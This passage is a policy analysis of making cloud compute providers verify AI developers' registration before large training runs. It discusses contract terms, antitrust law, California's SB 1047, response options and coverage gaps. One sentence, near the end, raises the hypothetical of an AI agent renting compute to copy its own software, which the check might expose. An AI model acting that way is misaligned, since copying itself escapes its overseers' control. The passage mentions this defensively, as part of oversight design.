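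The largest difference is in bargaining power. A marketplace with a million sellers loses little by suspending one, but a compute provider may earn a large share of its income from a single developer, which can threaten to take its next contract elsewhere. The penalties that work for packages and holiday flats would also be far too low. A fine of €100,000 would be roughly a thousandth of the price of renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations. If the maximum fine were a share of turnover, as in the Digital Services Act, providers would find it harder to treat it as a cost of doing business.

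Much of the EU's procedure could be copied directly. The seller is responsible for the accuracy of what it submits, so a fulfilment company that makes a reasonable effort does not have to guarantee the result. A compute provider would want the same protection if a developer gave it a forged receipt. The fulfilment company must also ask for a correction before it suspends the service, a rule that would suit training runs because stopping one abruptly is expensive.

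The EU's timetable for packaging registration would not suit a large training run. Authorities have up to 12 weeks to issue a registration number after they receive a complete application. New York City gives applicants at least 90 days to correct many faulty applications before it refuses them. A business that will run for years can tolerate these periods, but an AI developer could finish several large training runs in that time.

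The effect of a check also depends on the requirements for registering. Any company can join the German register by supplying its details, so the check increased registrations without obviously limiting who could trade. In New York City, many hosts could not qualify, and the same kind of check kept them off the platforms. A check on AI notifications would resemble the German one if the regulator had to accept every complete notification.

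## Whether providers would refuse, and which runs they would not see

Marketplaces and hosting companies check registers because the law requires it. Compute providers have no such duty, but they could make registration a condition of their contracts, and the largest clouds' standard terms already let them act against some unregistered developers. Providers would often lose money by doing so. An independent check would also miss about half of the computing power that five leading developers use, because that half comes from their own corporate groups.

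### What cloud contracts already allow

The general terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not appear to mention AI registration, but all three forbid unlawful use. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026), requires customers to comply with all laws "applicable to your use of the Services". Microsoft forbids uses of its online services that a law or regulation prohibits. Google forbids illegal activity and unlawful purposes.

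The differences in wording could matter in the EU. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3×10^25 operations for the EU market and never notifies the Commission. The developer has violated the AI Act by failing to notify, but the Act does not forbid the training. AWS could argue that a duty to report a model trained on its chips is a law applicable to the use of those chips. Microsoft and Google would have a weaker case, because the developer used the chips lawfully and broke the law only by failing to notify the Commission. In New York, where training without a required filing is unlawful, all three providers' clauses should apply.

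A ban on unlawful use does not require the customer to prove in advance that it is registered, and the provider needs evidence of a breach before it can act. A provider that wants proof first has to add a clause requiring it. AWS can change its standard agreement by posting a new version online, but a developer that rents 100,000 chips has probably negotiated its own contract, so the clause would have to be added to that contract.

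AWS can suspend a customer immediately for a material breach of its terms, or if the customer's use of the service could expose AWS to liability. It can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". A regulator that discovered an unregistered run could therefore ask AWS to stop it, and AWS could agree without waiting for a court order, but it could also decline.

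Microsoft promises to suspend a service only as far as reasonably necessary, and normally to give notice first. Its older Online Subscription Agreement, from March 2019, limits a suspension to the smallest necessary part of the service and gives most customers 60 days to fix the problem before Microsoft may end the subscription. Terms like these would suit a registration check, because the provider could pause the cluster reserved for training and leave the developer's public chatbot running.

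### Joint refusals and competition law

A provider that asks for proof of registration may lose the customer to one that does not. The large providers could address this by agreeing not to serve unregistered developers, but such an agreement could break competition law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering the reasons for them. ProMarket lists group boycotts, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone, among the practices that Section 1 covers.

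Showing that the developer was breaking the law would not give providers a complete defence. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers and argued that the insurers were using them illegally. The US Supreme Court said that competitors are not entitled to collude against a practice just because it is illegal. Safety is not a reliable defence either. Felstead describes an earlier case in which engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

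Felstead writes about AI developers that agree to pause their work, a more drastic restriction than refusing a few customers until they submit a form. A court might well accept the milder agreement. But a company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to. A cautious lawyer would probably advise a cloud company to stay out of any such agreement.

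Each provider can still adopt the check on its own, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Providers could also follow a public technical standard for what a receipt should contain and how to verify it, as long as each one decides for itself whether to refuse a customer. A law requiring the check would carry even less legal risk. Felstead notes that obeying a binding legal duty is plainly not a conspiracy, and this applies to compute providers as well as developers.

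Official guidance would help in the meantime, but according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. They have since asked for comments on a replacement. A company can also ask the agencies for an opinion on a specific plan. This often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent security problem, but cloud companies designing a registration check could wait.

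A bill from July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays to address certain AI risks, including biological weapons, serious threats to infrastructure and humans losing the ability to switch AI off. A missing registration is not one of these risks. A provider that joined others in refusing a customer would have to prove that it acted only to address a listed risk, which would be difficult if it knew only that the customer had not registered.

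A broader exemption looks unlikely. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for one so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the companies' sincerity. Most of the independent antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, although many would welcome guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

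### The duty on computing clusters in California's SB 1047

The fullest model for a legal duty is California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covers anyone who operates a computing cluster of the size that federal Order 14110 used. The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The operator then had to have written procedures to:

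- record who the customer was, how it paid, how to contact it and what it wanted the cluster for;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- confirm the customer's details and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale;
- log the internet addresses from which the customer connected, and when;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request;
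- be able to shut down promptly any computing the customer was using to train or run models.

The amount of computing power would have triggered the assessment, whatever the customer used it for. Even a company that used it only to answer its users' questions could have triggered the assessment, and the operator would then have asked about its plans. This is similar to the design in which the provider screens contracts by size and investigates the large ones. Because the assessment was to be repeated, a developer also could not have relied on last year's answers for this year's run.

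But the bill did not require operators to refuse anyone. They had to be able to shut a customer down, but the bill did not specify when they should. They did not have to report suspicious customers either. The attorney general could see the records only by asking for them, and would have needed some reason to ask.

The bill also required a developer to publish a safety protocol, with sensitive passages removed, and send a copy to the attorney general before it started to train a covered model. An operator could have looked for the protocol online before supplying the chips. One more sentence in the bill, requiring operators to withhold the chips if there was no protocol, would have created something very close to a registration check. The protocol would have been only loosely tied to a particular run, because it did not have to identify the cluster or the dates.

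The cost test would have raised the threshold as computing prices fell. At $3 per chip-hour, $100 million rents 33 million B200 chip-hours, enough for about 1.1×10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. If the price per operation halved, a developer could reach 2.2×10^26 operations before its model was covered, ignoring the adjustment for inflation. A provider could easily track this change because it sets the price, but the bill left the cost estimate to the developer.

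An operator that broke these rules risked a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. At the same price, renting 100,000 chips for ten minutes costs $50,000. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which a large provider would have taken more seriously.

The bill required operators of computing clusters to check their customers, so a company that trained in its own data centre would have had no customer to check, though it would still have had to meet the bill's requirements for developers. California dropped the operators' duties in SB 53, the narrower law that followed. The California Legislature (2025) summarises SB 53 as a set of requirements for developers and a plan for a public computing cluster, and does not mention customer checks by operators of private clusters.

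### Refusing, delaying or reporting

If a customer isn't registered, the provider can refuse to supply the chips, withhold them until the customer explains why, or supply them and tell the regulator. The best choice depends on how many unregistered customers are likely to be exempt.

Suppose ten unregistered customers each order 10,000 B200s for 60 days, and the provider asks whether they have notified the European Commission. Nine are exempt and one is in breach, but the provider cannot tell which. At $3 per chip-hour, each contract is worth $43 million.

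| Response to all ten | Effect on the developer in breach | Cost to the nine lawful customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | Cannot train with this provider | Lose contracts worth $389 million |
| Delay by five days | Has to file or give a false explanation | Lose chip time worth $32 million |
| Report and supply | Starts on time, but the regulator knows | Lose no chip time, but the regulator learns of their plans |

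At 40% utilisation, each cluster would take about 13 days to pass 10^25 operations, so a regulator that acted on the report within a week could still reach the developer before then. It would have less time with larger clusters, since 100,000 of the same chips would pass 10^25 in little more than a day.

A short delay before the run is a good first response for the largest orders, and a report to the regulator is enough for smaller ones. Refusing the order makes sense if the customer will not explain itself or the regulator confirms a breach. Once a run has started, the provider should normally report before stopping it, because a mistaken shutdown would interrupt work in progress.

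Reporting customers to a regulator may conflict with a provider's confidentiality promises. AWS, for example, promises not to disclose customers' content to any government unless the law or a binding order requires it. A customer's name and chip-hours are probably not content, but they are commercially sensitive, so a provider's contract should permit it to report them. A legal duty to report would remove any doubt about whether the provider may disclose them.

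Under current standard terms, the customer bears most of the cost of a provider's mistake. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and unavailable services, and a suspended customer still owes fees incurred during the suspension. AWS normally caps any remaining liability at what the customer paid for the services in question over the previous 12 months, so the cap would be zero if it wrongly turned away a new customer who had not yet paid anything. Microsoft's 2019 agreement has a similar cap and excludes compensation for interrupted business.

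Under these terms, a provider loses little by mistakenly refusing a new, small customer, but it could lose billions in future business if a mistake drives away an established developer. Without further rules, providers would probably be strictest with newcomers, who are least able to withstand a delay, and most patient with the developers whose runs are largest. A law could correct this by setting the same short deadline for every customer, requiring written reasons for a refusal, and making the provider pay for delays caused by its carelessness.

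### Providers that invest in their customers

The largest cloud companies also invest in the developers they supply. After OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. By then Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google more than $3 billion. Later funding will have changed these figures. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others.

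If a provider with a stake in its customer holds up a run, it earns less rent, and its investment loses value if a competitor releases a better model first. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, or roughly $137 million a day. A provider that supplied a tenth of this would earn more in six minutes than SB 1047's penalty for a first violation.

The conflict is less severe than it appears from these numbers, because the developer can avoid any delay by filing a form. An investor also has good reason to want the form filed, since an EU fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover would reduce the value of its stake. A provider is most likely to ignore a missing registration when the developer has a reason not to file, such as wanting to keep a run secret or claiming an exemption that the provider's own lawyers doubt.

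Some providers have the opposite incentive because they compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and SpaceX, whose own models come from its division SpaceXAI, rents chips to both Anthropic and Google. Such a provider could use a registration check to delay a rival or to find out when the rival's next large run will start. A signed receipt that reveals only a reference number would limit what the provider learns, and a fixed deadline would limit how long it could delay the run. The developer should also be able to appeal to the regulator if the provider rejects a valid receipt.

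Independent providers such as CoreWeave have no large models of their own to protect, but they may depend on a few very large customers. So the conflict between a provider's income and its duty to check would remain even if the cloud companies sold all their shares in AI developers. An auditor who could see the provider's records would be a better safeguard than a ban on investment. SB 1047's seven-year record-keeping rule would have supplied the records, but its penalties would have needed to be much higher.

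### How much computing power a check would reach

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured as the equivalent number of H100 chips. The last column shows who would have carried out most of the registration checks.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | Who would check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Outside providers |
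| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its own group |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Outside providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly its own group |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Its own group |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 2.9 million of the 6.1 million, or 48%. An outside company could therefore have checked about half of the computing power in the table. The estimate is rough because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. The outside share was 53% if DeepMind's figure was at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and 41% if it was at the top. Epoch AI also notes that Meta has agreed to rent some chips from cloud companies, which would raise the share slightly.

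The outside share could fall if more developers buy their own chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are interested in doing so, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. A developer that owns its chips may still keep them in someone else's data centre. A law could cover this arrangement by putting the duty on whoever operates the cluster, as SB 1047 did, but it would have to define the chips' owner as a customer.

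A company that trains on its own machines would be checking itself, but lawmakers could at least require the unit that runs its chips to keep the developer's registration receipt on file for an auditor. A regulator can also ask Google or Meta directly about their training runs. It has more need of cloud companies' help in finding developers it has never heard of.

Such a developer could look for chips in many places. According to Epoch AI, the five leading developers in the table do not use most of the world's AI computing power, although their share may grow. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five owners are American, so a US law that covered American companies' chips anywhere in the world would reach at least that share. It would also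 reach smaller American owners such as CoreWeave.

The other 29% is still a serious gap. Performing 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, less than 2% of what OpenAI alone was using. A provider with a tiny share of the world's chips could host a run above New York's threshold. A percentage of global computing power is therefore a poor measure of how hard it would be to find a provider that does not check.

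The EU would face the reverse problem. None of the five largest owners of AI chips is European, but all of them do business in the EU and would have to follow an EU rule for customers that sell models there. The EU would struggle to enforce that rule against a provider with no European business. The data described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sort chips by owner and type, so they do not show how many are in Europe or elsewhere beyond the reach of American law.

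Heim and colleagues conclude that several countries would need to adopt such a scheme, because developers could otherwise move their work to places with weaker rules. The United States could also extend the check abroad through its control over chip exports. Egan and Heim report a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to sell the most advanced American chips only to buyers that agree to minimum standards. Those standards could include a promise to check customers' registrations. The export rule of November 2026 already requires foreign data centres to find out who owns their customers, so the additional work would be small. However, requiring them to check an American register might cause significant diplomatic friction.

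Runs below the threshold are the largest category of AI computing that a check would not cover, and most of them are excluded on purpose. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and half for inference. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and training computing in 2024 went to experiments, and that other developers follow the same pattern. If this was still true in 2025, the final training runs of OpenAI's models used less than a quarter of its computing power.

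The largest developers' main models are unlikely to fall below the threshold by accident. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed 10^26 operations in about 40 hours, if all of them had worked on one model. But nobody appears to have published how many runs fall just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations, or how much computing power those runs use. Compute providers could produce these figures from their own invoices without naming customers, and regulators could then see how many developers a lower threshold would add.

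### Whether registration is worth checking

A critic could still object that registration has nothing to do with safety. A developer can file a perfect notification and then train a model that helps people make biological weapons. The receipt shows only that the regulator knows about the run, not that anyone has examined it. If customers and investors treat registration as approval, the check could even make a careless developer look responsible.

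One reply, from Egan and Heim's case for oversight through compute providers, is that a government has to identify the companies doing the most advanced work before it can discuss their risks with them, and that the contact would teach officials more about the technology. Even when a regulator already knows a developer, it learns from the registration when a run will start and how large it will be, while there is still time to ask about safeguards.

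This is a good argument for registration but a weaker one for making compute providers check it, because the check adds information only if some developers would otherwise fail to register. There is no evidence yet on how many would fail to do so, since New York's duty has not begun and the Commission has published no list.

SB 1047 suggests one way to make the check reveal more about safety. If a developer had to publish a safety protocol before training, the provider could confirm that one existed. The provider would not judge the contents, which cloud companies are badly placed to do, but the public and the regulator could. However, a missing or late protocol would then delay the run, and a protocol is a much longer document than a notification.

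Egan and Heim mention that an AI agent might try to rent computing power for itself, for instance to copy its own software. The same request to explain who is training what could also expose such a customer. A provider that required a registered legal entity would turn the agent away, or at least find out which company it was pretending to be.

A second objection is that registration helps large companies keep out small ones. People already suspect the leading developers of this. When the developers asked for permission to slow down together, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. Both were criticising an antitrust exemption, which would let companies restrict competition directly. Requiring every large developer to file a short form does not let them do that.

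The form also costs little compared with the run. Heim and colleagues similarly expect little effect on competition because their proposals apply only to customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

The risk to newcomers comes from how providers would carry out the check. A start-up could wait five days while a cloud company that sells a competing model reviews its paperwork, whereas Google, as its own provider, would not have to wait. Without the short filing for exempt customers, an exempt start-up would have no receipt that a provider could verify in seconds, so the filing would help small companies more than excusing them from the check would.

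The argument that regulators first need to know who is training what also depends on their using the information. New York's office made its first full-time appointment only in September 2026. If it received 20 notices of large runs in its first year, it could file them all but examine very few.
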